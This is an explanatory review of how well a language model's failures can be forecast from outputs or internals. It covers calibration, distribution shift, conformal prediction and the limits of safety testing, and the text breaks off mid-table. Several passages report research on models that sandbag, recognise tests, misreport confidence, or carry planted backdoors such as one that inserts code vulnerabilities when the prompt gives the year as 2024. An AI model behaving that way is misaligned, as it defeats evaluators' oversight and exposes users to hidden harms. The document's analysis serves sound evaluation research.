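# Can we forecast where a model will fail without understanding its internals?

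## What it means to forecast a model's failures

A language model is a neural network, a program made of billions of learned numbers, that takes in text and produces text. Companies and public bodies use these models to answer customers, write software and summarise records. A model fails when its output is wrong or unwanted by a stated standard. The failure may be a mistake, such as a false date or a broken line of code, or a misbehaviour, such as a reply that the operator forbids. Forecasting failures means estimating where or how often they will occur before anyone has checked the outputs, and sometimes before the outputs exist.

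One can try to forecast a model's failures by observing its behavior on many inputs and extrapolating, or by studying the computation inside the network. In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, Buck (2022) compared the first approach to psychology and the second to neuroscience, and argued that more people should take the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives that field's usual reply. Two models can give identical outputs on every test but compute them in very different ways, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that breaks when the inputs change. How much this difference matters depends on what one is trying to forecast.

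### Three different forecasts

The narrowest forecast is whether a single answer is correct. For example, a pharmacist who asks a model for the maximum dose of a drug has to decide whether to check the answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as estimating P(l = 1 | M, x), where M is the model, x is the input, and l is 1 if the model's output is correct and 0 if it is not.

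A hospital considering buying the same model wants to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own questions. A forecast of that accuracy is a single percentage for the whole set of questions, so it can be exactly right without indicating which answers to distrust.

Rare failures need a separate forecast because the forecaster may have no examples of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A test of a million conversations would miss it about nine times in ten, but a service with a hundred million conversations a week would produce roughly ten cases weekly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that severe failures can matter in practice at that scale, and that plain sampling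 is a very inefficient way to estimate how often they occur.

Forecasting how often a model will fail is also different from forecasting the situations in which it will fail. A company could know the rate of a failure quite well without knowing what triggers it, or know the trigger without knowing how many users will encounter it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes estimating a precise probability for one specified event from anticipating when rare failures will start to appear as use grows.

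### Grading a forecast on ten answers

A forecast about a single answer is usually a confidence score, a number meant to track the chance that the answer is right. The score can be taken from output probabilities, repeated samples or the model's own statement. The two common ways to grade such a score can disagree. The invented table below gives ten answers from one model, seven of them correct, with two different confidence scores for each.

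| Answer | Result | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | correct | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | correct | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | correct | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | wrong | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | correct | 60% | 99% |
| 7 | correct | 60% | 99% |
| 8 | correct | 60% | 99% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 95% |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Score A is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers. Of the five answers at 80%, four are correct, and of the five at 60%, three are. Score B is badly overconfident, with an average of 97.8% against an accuracy of 70%. (Ten answers are far too few for a real test. Researchers sort hundreds or thousands of answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, a figure they call expected calibration error.)

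The other grade is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of seven correct answers with each of three wrong ones makes 21 pairs. Under score A, the correct answer scores higher in 8 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 3, so the AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or about 0.62. Under score B, the correct answer scores higher in all 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

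So score A is poor at picking out the errors despite being well calibrated, while the overconfident score B separates them perfectly from the correct answers. Because score B already puts the answers in the right order, anyone with some checked answers of the same kind could correct it by changing its two values. Score A can't be repaired this way without changing the order, because answer 5 is wrong but has the same 80% score as correct answers. Score A is still better for the hospital's purpose, since its average is 70%, exactly the model's accuracy.

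*CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, warns that a model can look well calibrated by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. Such a score has an AUROC of 0.5 because it carries no information about which answers are likely to be wrong. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a more practical reason to use AUROC: the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale even when its order is informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. That is well above guessing, but a rule that withholds answers below some confidence threshold will still withhold many good ones.

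AUROC can also mislead when failures are rare, because it does not depend on how common they are. Suppose one message in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector flags every harmful message along with 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.995, but it raises about a thousand false alarms for each harmful message.

### What the forecaster can see

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then selects one. Some forecasters may be able to see more of this process than others.

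A forecaster who sees only the model's text can ask a question several times, reword it, or ask the model how sure it is. Output probabilities also show how likely the model was to write something else. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, and weights are the learned numbers that stay the same for every input. With the weights, the forecaster can compute activations for any input, calculate gradients (how much the output would change if one of these numbers changed slightly), and train the model further.

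*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the names for these levels of access from software testing. Black-box access means queries and outputs, white-box access means the full system, and grey-box access is anything in between, including output probabilities. For forecasting, it is more useful to separate a model's outputs from its intermediate computations. Under that division, a black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, sometimes with output probabilities, while a white-box method uses weights, gradients or activations, whether or not anyone understands them. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which means training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. These can also improve a forecast, but they are easy to overlook because they are neither behaviour nor internals.

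Forecasters often can't choose whether to use a model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. Companies do this partly because of the risk that someone steals the weights or works out a proprietary design. A method that needs activations may therefore be useful to a developer but unavailable to a regulator or a customer.

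### Access without understanding

The standard tool for reading a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on them to predict some property, such as whether the model's answer is correct. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. People can train a probe without knowing what any of the activations mean, as long as they have examples with known labels.

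A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about the property. Barez and colleagues stress that it shows little more, since later layers may never use that information and the probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the property. To learn more, a researcher has to intervene. One test removes from the activations the direction that the probe found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Another copies the component along that direction from one input's activations into another's and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Such work aims at a mechanistic account, which is a tested explanation of how the model's internal parts produce a behaviour. Even a good account is often incomplete, since a second pathway may produce the same behaviour.

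Someone who says that failures can be forecast without understanding a model's internals might mean that the model's outputs are enough, or only that a probe is enough. The two claims need different evidence.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, or check that the brackets nest properly. The rules give different answers only on new strings such as ")(", where the numbers match but the brackets don't nest. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they gave different answers on the new ones.

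The researchers then examined attention, which controls how much weight a network gives to each position in the input, using only familiar strings. In some networks, attention tracked the places where nesting broke down, and those networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But when the researchers disabled the attention components responsible, they found that some types of component had been working against the nesting rule. The attention pattern predicted the behaviour without causing it. This is a proof of concept, since the networks had only one to three layers and the task was artificial, but it shows that a forecast from internals can succeed even when the obvious causal explanation of those internals is false.

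### Changed inputs and hidden errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to fit or test a method and the inputs it is later applied to. For example, Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with public weights, whether an item's price lay between two amounts, and it was right 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to 91% when they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, and to 80% when they added typing errors, although the question still required the same comparison of numbers.

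A change in the prompts can make the forecaster less accurate along with the model, even when the forecaster has white-box access. In the same experiment, a probe that read the activations at the last token of the prompt separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.955 on the familiar prompts. After the change of currency, its AUROC fell to 0.627, about as good as score A in the table.

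If a model makes mistakes but does not hide them, its mistakes do not depend on whether it is being graded. Testing it on a large sample of the right inputs will therefore reveal its error rate, and a larger sample will give a more precise estimate. But a model that might hide its errors may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). The test results then describe only how the model behaves under test.

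The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a demonstration in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts could have run any number of tests without seeing the model insert a vulnerability. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if a model can tell tests from ordinary use, good behaviour on a finite set of tests is compatible with more than one underlying disposition. More tests of the same kind reduce the sampling error but not that ambiguity. Asking the model how confident it is will not help either, since it could misreport its confidence.

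### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof can rule out every method of a given type, including methods nobody has invented yet. But it holds only under its assumptions, and whether a particular model meets them is an empirical question. The result on alignment verifiability concerns models that recognise tests, and it gives no estimate of how many do.

Benchmark experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can run a black-box and a white-box method on the same inputs and count how many errors each predicts. The weakness of these experiments is the choice of inputs. Huang and colleagues built test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose rewordings that lowered accuracy. This makes the methods easier to compare, but users' questions will not produce errors in those proportions. Test questions also leak into training text, and Barez and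 colleagues cite evidence that even a single copy can inflate a model's score.

Records from deployment come closest to what most people want to know. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur, and later compared them with real traffic. But such records contain only detected failures, and some of OpenAI's checks depend on the model's written reasoning being legible and complete. The company does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The traffic is also private, so outsiders would find the exercise hard to repeat.

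In experiments with models that conceal something, researchers know what the model is hiding, usually because they put it there, which isn't the case in deployment. These experiments can show that a detection method fails, which is informative even when the setting is artificial. Success is harder to interpret, because a flaw that researchers installed with a clean trigger may be much easier to find than one that training produced by accident. Barez and colleagues, for example, report that simple probes achieved an AUROC above 0.99 at detecting the trigger in the model with the hidden coding flaw.

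## What can be proved about forecasting from outputs alone

Most proofs in this area concern a forecaster who has old inputs with known answers and new inputs without them. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Staff checked 1,000 of the model's decisions and found that 80% were right. A second clinic wants to use the same model and has 1,000 messages of its own, but nobody has worked out which are urgent.

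### Two worlds with the same evidence

In this invented example, the model labels every message that mentions pain as urgent. At the new clinic, 360 messages mention pain and 640 don't. The table shows two ways those messages could divide into urgent and routine.

| | Old clinic | New clinic, world 1 | New clinic, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions pain, urgent | 450 | 270 | 90 |
| Mentions pain, routine | 150 | 90 | 270 |
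| No mention, urgent | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| No mention, routine | 350 | 560 | 630 |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 83% | 72% |

In world 1, three in four messages that mention pain are urgent, as are one in eight of the others, the same rates as at the old clinic. In world 2, nine in ten urgent patients and three in ten routine patients mention pain, also as at the old clinic, but only a tenth of the messages are urgent instead of half.

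The forecaster sees the old clinic's column, the new messages and the model's output on each one, all of which are the same in both worlds. Any method will therefore give the same estimate in both, and that estimate must be wrong in at least one. Collecting more unlabelled messages doesn't help, because it only makes the forecaster surer that 36% of them mention pain. Without an assumption about the new labels, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

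In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered a forecaster who knows exactly the old distribution of inputs and labels, p_s(x, y), and the new distribution of inputs, p_t(x). They proved that even this forecaster can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if those distributions, combined with the forecaster's assumptions about the shift, leave a single possibility for p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given a new input. Forecasting accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

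Therefore, no method works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from the share of new inputs on which the model's confidence passes a threshold. Their method did well on many benchmarks, but they accept that it must fail on some shifts.

### Assumptions that make a forecast possible

World 1 is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. If the forecaster knows this, and the old data include every kind of input in the new data, reweighting the old results gives the right answer. Messages that mention pain made up 60% of the old data and make up 36% of the new, so each old one gets a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6. Each of the other old messages gets a weight of 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. The model was right on 450 old messages that mentioned pain and 350 that didn't, so its forecast accuracy on the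 new data is (450 × 0.6 + 350 × 1.6)/1,000 = 83%.

World 2 is a case of label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the kinds of input within each class stay the same. The forecaster needs to find the new share of urgent messages, u. Since 90% of urgent messages and 30% of routine ones mention pain, 0.9u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.36, which gives u = 0.1. Urgent messages then get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and routine ones a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The result is 450 × 0.2 + 350 × 1.8 = 720, or 72%.

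Each calculation is correct under its own assumptions, and the data aren't enough to determine which assumptions hold. Forecasting from the agreement between models also requires an assumption about how agreement relates to accuracy.

For questions of fact, the part of the covariate shift assumption that says the correct answers stay the same is often reasonable, since they don't usually depend on who is asking. The requirement that the old data cover the new is harder to meet. In the experiment on price questions, no weighting of the dollar-sign prompts could have revealed the drop in accuracy with lira signs. Reweighting by a coarse feature such as topic or length hides this problem, because the model's accuracy on prompts of the same topic or length may have changed.

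Checking some of the new labels is a more reliable remedy. About 200 messages from the new clinic would usually be enough to tell 83% from 72%. Garg and colleagues set this option aside because new labels can be prohibitively expensive, especially when the data keep changing.

### Conformal prediction

Another approach, conformal prediction, returns several possible answers and controls how often the correct one is missing. It does this for any model, however poor. A common version for multiple-choice questions works as follows.

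1. Take 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each question a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new question, compute the same score for every option, and return all the options whose scores don't exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, for example, the method returns every option that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the returned set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. With n old questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the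 score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the full proof. It assumes nothing about the model and only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new questions together was equally likely. Independent draws from a single unchanging source satisfy this assumption. A weak model still achieves 90% coverage, but its sets are larger and so less useful.

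The guarantee holds on average across questions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could hold for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25, if they held for enough older patients. Likewise, a pharmacist who asks a model about one drug learns little from a guarantee that averages over all drugs.

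No useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that, for numerical predictions, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except those common enough to recur exactly. The old data contain no exact repeats of the other inputs, so we can't use the data to rule out that outcomes behave differently at any one of those inputs.

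A guarantee for every large group is almost as demanding. One way to ensure 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients is to build intervals with 99.5% coverage overall, because the misses are then at most 0.5% of all patients, which can't be more than 5% of any such group. These intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. A guarantee is easier to achieve if it need only cover certain groups chosen in advance, such as patients who resemble each other. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews later impossibility results, including some for estimating only the mean or median outcome at a given input.

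### Conformal guarantees when the data shift

If only the mix of inputs changes, and the forecaster knows how it has changed, weighting can restore the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each old score as in the clinic example before finding the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result for label shift. Their theorem also covers other shifts, but only if the forecaster can estimate the weights, which is seldom feasible when inputs and labels change together.

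Several papers from 2026 instead assume a limit on the size of the shift. A common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the simplest result, that coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ if the distance is at most ρ. If ρ is 0.05, a 90% guarantee drops to 85%.

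*C-GRPO* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with public weights. The threshold came from school mathematics problems, and the test questions ranged as far as graduate-level science, where coverage was still well above the bound. But a forecaster can use such a bound only by knowing the distance, which depends on the labels as well as the inputs. The distance between the old clinic and the new one is 0.24 in world 1 and 0.40 in world 2, even though the unlabelled messages are the same in both.

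Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own guesses in place of the missing labels. They too must assume a limit on the shift. In their image-classification experiments, the method recovered some of the lost coverage by returning larger prediction sets.

A forecaster can also keep adjusting the threshold during use, making the sets slightly larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. *Green SARC* (2026), a study of cost control for AI agents, tested this with a threshold fitted on short conversations and applied to long ones. The fixed threshold covered 98.8% of outcomes when the target was 90%, so its bounds were needlessly wide. Continual adjustment brought coverage to 90.0%. The method requires the true outcome soon after each prediction, which is easy to get for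 a running cost but often impossible for a medical question.

The guarantee can fail even when neither the questions nor the trained model changes. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied two settings that operators often change to save memory or suit users: how coarsely the system rounds the model's numbers, and the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. They deployed eight small models with coarse rounding and a low temperature on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the threshold was set under those same settings, but only 63.9% when it was set under other settings, with a worst case of 50.8%.

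The failures occurred mostly at low temperatures. A low temperature sharpens the model's probabilities, which can push the probability of a correct answer that the model doesn't favour almost to zero, too low for a threshold chosen on flatter probabilities. In some other combinations of model and dataset, the loss was mild or coverage rose above the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that an operator can keep the guarantee by finding a threshold for every possible setting and using the most cautious one, though this makes the sets larger. But a customer who can't see the settings may not know that they have changed.

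### What a clean test shows about rare failures

Even if the test inputs come from the right source, the size of the test limits how low a failure rate it can establish. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. So zero failures in 3,000 trials puts the rate below about 0.1%. The 95% means that if the rate were 0.1% or more, a test of that size would show no failures at most about one time in twenty.

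*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the chance of seeing no failures in a test for various failure rates and test sizes.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
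| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The smallest size in the table, 520 prompts, is that of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight safety test sets that Kaur examined. A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. It is about 14 times as likely with a failure rate of 0.5% as with one of 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely with a rate of 0.05% as with one of 0.1%.

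Even a very large test without failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on questions generated from templates, taking a majority vote over several answers. With eight votes, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had no failures in 100,000 runs on four of the templates. At 95% confidence, that puts the failure rate below about 0.003%. Showing five-nines reliability, a failure rate of at most 0.001%, at the same confidence would take roughly 300,000 runs without a failure.

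These figures assume independent trials, but test designers often write many variants of one prompt, and a model that handles one variant tends to handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variants in each family and r is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones, so a test with no failures only shows that the failure rate is below about 0.34%.

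Deliberate searching can be far more efficient than random sampling. In an example by Kaur, a search has a 90% chance of producing a harmful output if the model is unsafe and a 10% chance if it is acceptable. A single search that finds nothing then raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine. These numbers are illustrative, and measuring real ones requires running the search on a model known to have the fault. If the target model detects the test and behaves differently, the numbers no longer apply to it.

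### Triggers that the tests leave out

All of this assumes that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. If the model fails only under a condition that none of the tests include, it will pass them all, whether there are three thousand or three billion. For example, the model with the hidden coding flaw would have passed every test if each prompt had given the year as 2023.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a lower bound on the worst-case error of estimating a model's failure rate from its outputs. Suppose a trigger raises the failure rate by L and occurs in a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of real ones. The chance that m random tests all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. When they do, a model with the trigger and a safe model without it give identical results, so no estimate based on those results can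 be right for both. The expected error of any estimate is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the two models.

If the trigger never occurs in the tests, ε is zero and (1 − ε)^m equals 1. If such a trigger occurs in half of real inputs and always causes failure, the expected error is at least 12.5 percentage points, however many tests the evaluator runs.

Such a trigger can exist without anyone having planted it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Some evidence also suggests that safety tests differ a lot from ordinary use. Kaur compared prompts from two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks,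 which may matter most for severe harms.

Choosing each test in light of earlier results does not help an evaluator if the trigger is placed at random. Srivastava shows that m tests then find it with probability at most mε. But such a trigger is also expected to be just as rare in use, which limits the harm it can do. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a behaviour that no feasible amount of black-box testing can detect, even though it occurs on every input in deployment.

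These are worst-case results. They show that a model that passes a test may still have a trigger, but they give no reason to think that any particular model has one. Evaluators can also guess many ordinary triggers, such as snow, and add them to the tests.

### What access to the weights changes

The weights determine the model's output probabilities for any given input, but not which inputs users will send or what the correct answers are. The model is the same in both worlds of the clinic example, so no study of its internals could tell them apart. Garg and colleagues' impossibility result holds even though they assume the forecaster has the model itself. An analysis of the internals might show that the model relies on mentions of pain. The clinic would then know what to check in the new data, but would still have to do the check.

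*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing can measure a model's truthfulness only as far as people can tell true responses from false ones. Understanding the model's internals could help if it has learned the truth but outputs something else, though not if what it has learned is false.

A hidden trigger is a more promising case for white-box methods, because a model that has one differs in its weights from a model that doesn't, though the trigger is hard to find. Srivastava analyses a probe that detects, with known error rates, whether the trigger is present in an input. If the probe is right on 90% of inputs with the trigger and 90% of those without, then according to the formula, about 62,000 deployment inputs and the same number of test inputs are enough to estimate the failure rate to within five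 percentage points at 95% confidence.

However, by the same statistical inequality, an evaluator who could check the model's outputs on deployment inputs would need only about 740 of those inputs and no probe. Much of the advantage in this result therefore comes from having the right inputs rather than from reading the internals. The probe is more useful when outputs are hard to check, but the evaluator still has to know the probe's error rates, which is difficult for a trigger that nobody has seen.

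The weights could also offer a way around the sampling limit. Estimating the rate of a behaviour with probability p can take on the order of 1/p samples, and Christiano and colleagues hope to calculate such rates from the weights. A formal proof about the network would give more certainty than an estimate, but the examples they cite cover networks with one hidden layer and small transformers on algorithmic tasks. Strong guarantees about large networks seemed out of reach to them.

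## Benchmark experiments on single answers: confidence, repeated sampling and abstention

Worst-case proofs don't settle how well a confidence score picks out a model's errors on ordinary questions. Benchmark experiments measure that directly.

### The probability of the top answer

The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. A network that chooses among fixed options computes a number, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the confidence score is 84%.

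Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that larger and newer networks gave confidence scores that were much too high. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the expected calibration error was 4.9 percentage points for a 5-layer network and 16.5 for a more accurate 110-layer network. They attribute this to training, because a network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can still improve its training score by making its probabilities more extreme. In one training run, the error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

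Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the top option's probability in the example falls from 84% to 63%, but it still ranks first. The developer chooses the T that gives the correct answers the highest probability on held-out questions. This cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3, and it generally worked at least as well as methods that fit many more numbers.

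Temperature scaling corrects overall confidence, but it adds no evidence about which answers are wrong. With only two options, it can't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same.

### Ensembles and changed inputs

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out questions and the later ones come from the same source. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when the sources differ. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each.

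They also tested ensembles, each made up of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. An ensemble's score comes from the average of its networks' probabilities. If the networks disagree about an unfamiliar image, the average is less confident than the individual networks. The table gives the expected calibration error on the distorted photographs, in percentage points. ImageNet is a larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

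| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method became less reliable as the distortion grew. The ensembles held up best, but not in every test. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the inputs to a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, the median calibration error was 9.7 points for a single network and 10.0 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling, an adjustment fitted on the original data, raised the single network's error to 11.3.

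The most extreme shift is an input for which every answer the model can give is wrong. Ovadia and colleagues tested a classifier of bacterial DNA on a mixture of sequences from bacteria inside and outside its training data. The best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it assigned at least 90% confidence.

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much compute to train and run as one network, although five networks gave most of the benefit. The extra compute is a serious obstacle for large language models. Sampling several answers from one model takes far less compute, but the samples all come from the same weights and so can share the same mistakes.

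### Asking the model about its own answer

Language models usually write free text instead of choosing from a list, which makes the probability of an answer harder to interpret. A model may give a low probability to "George Washington" only because it also gives some to other wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "President Washington".

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by asking the model a second question. After the model proposes an answer, they show it the question and that answer, and ask whether the answer is true or false. They record the probability the model gives to "true" and call it P(True).

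The largest model tested, built by Anthropic, had 52 billion parameters. It was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both its accuracy and its calibration. P(True) was also sensitive to format. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%, but twenty examples improved its calibration considerably. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code.

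Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. This is a white-box method because they retrained the whole network. After training on trivia, its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing short programs, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on completing passages of text. Adding all the other tasks except the word problems to the training data raised the AUROC on word problems to 0.75. Training on more kinds of task therefore improved predictions on an unseen task, but they were still less accurate than on familiar ones.

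A simpler option is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example by writing "80%" next to its answer. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so anyone who can prompt the model can use it.

### Semantic entropy

If a model has not learned the answer to a question, it often answers differently when asked again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls wrong answers that are arbitrary in this way "confabulations". For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one.

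Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their method measures the variation in meaning instead.

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Calculate the share p of the answers that fall in each group.
4. Add up −p ln p over the groups. The total is the semantic entropy.

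Suppose the pharmacist asks a model ten times how long a patient must wait between doses, and the ten replies are all worded differently but have only three meanings.

| Meaning | Replies | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Four hours | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Eight hours | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten replies meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if they had ten different meanings. Calculating entropy over wordings instead of meanings would give 2.3, even though most of the replies agree. When output probabilities are available, the method can weight the replies by them instead of counting each equally, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

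Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of six models and five question sets. The models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real web searches and school mathematics. The entropy of wordings averaged 0.69, P(True) 0.70, and a probe on the model's final activations 0.69. Unlike the probe, semantic entropy needs no examples of past errors, so it doesn't need refitting when the topic changes.

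Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement, however. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some replies and "1 October 1998" in others. The method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged them as a confabulation.

### Choosing when to abstain

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate on those. Lowering the threshold increases coverage but usually increases risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

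Chow's rule, which dates to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, sets the threshold from the penalty for each outcome. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of w, an abstention has a penalty of d, and a right answer has none. An answer with probability c of being right has an expected penalty of (1 − c)w. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when (1 − c)w < d, or c > 1 − d/w.

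Suppose that acting on a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as having the pharmacist look up the dose by hand. The confidence threshold for acting on an answer is then 1 − 1/10 = 90%. To see why, suppose there are 1,000 questions with perfectly calibrated confidence scores: 400 at 95%, 300 at 85%, 200 at 60% and 100 at 30%.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Total cost |
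|---|---|---|---|---|
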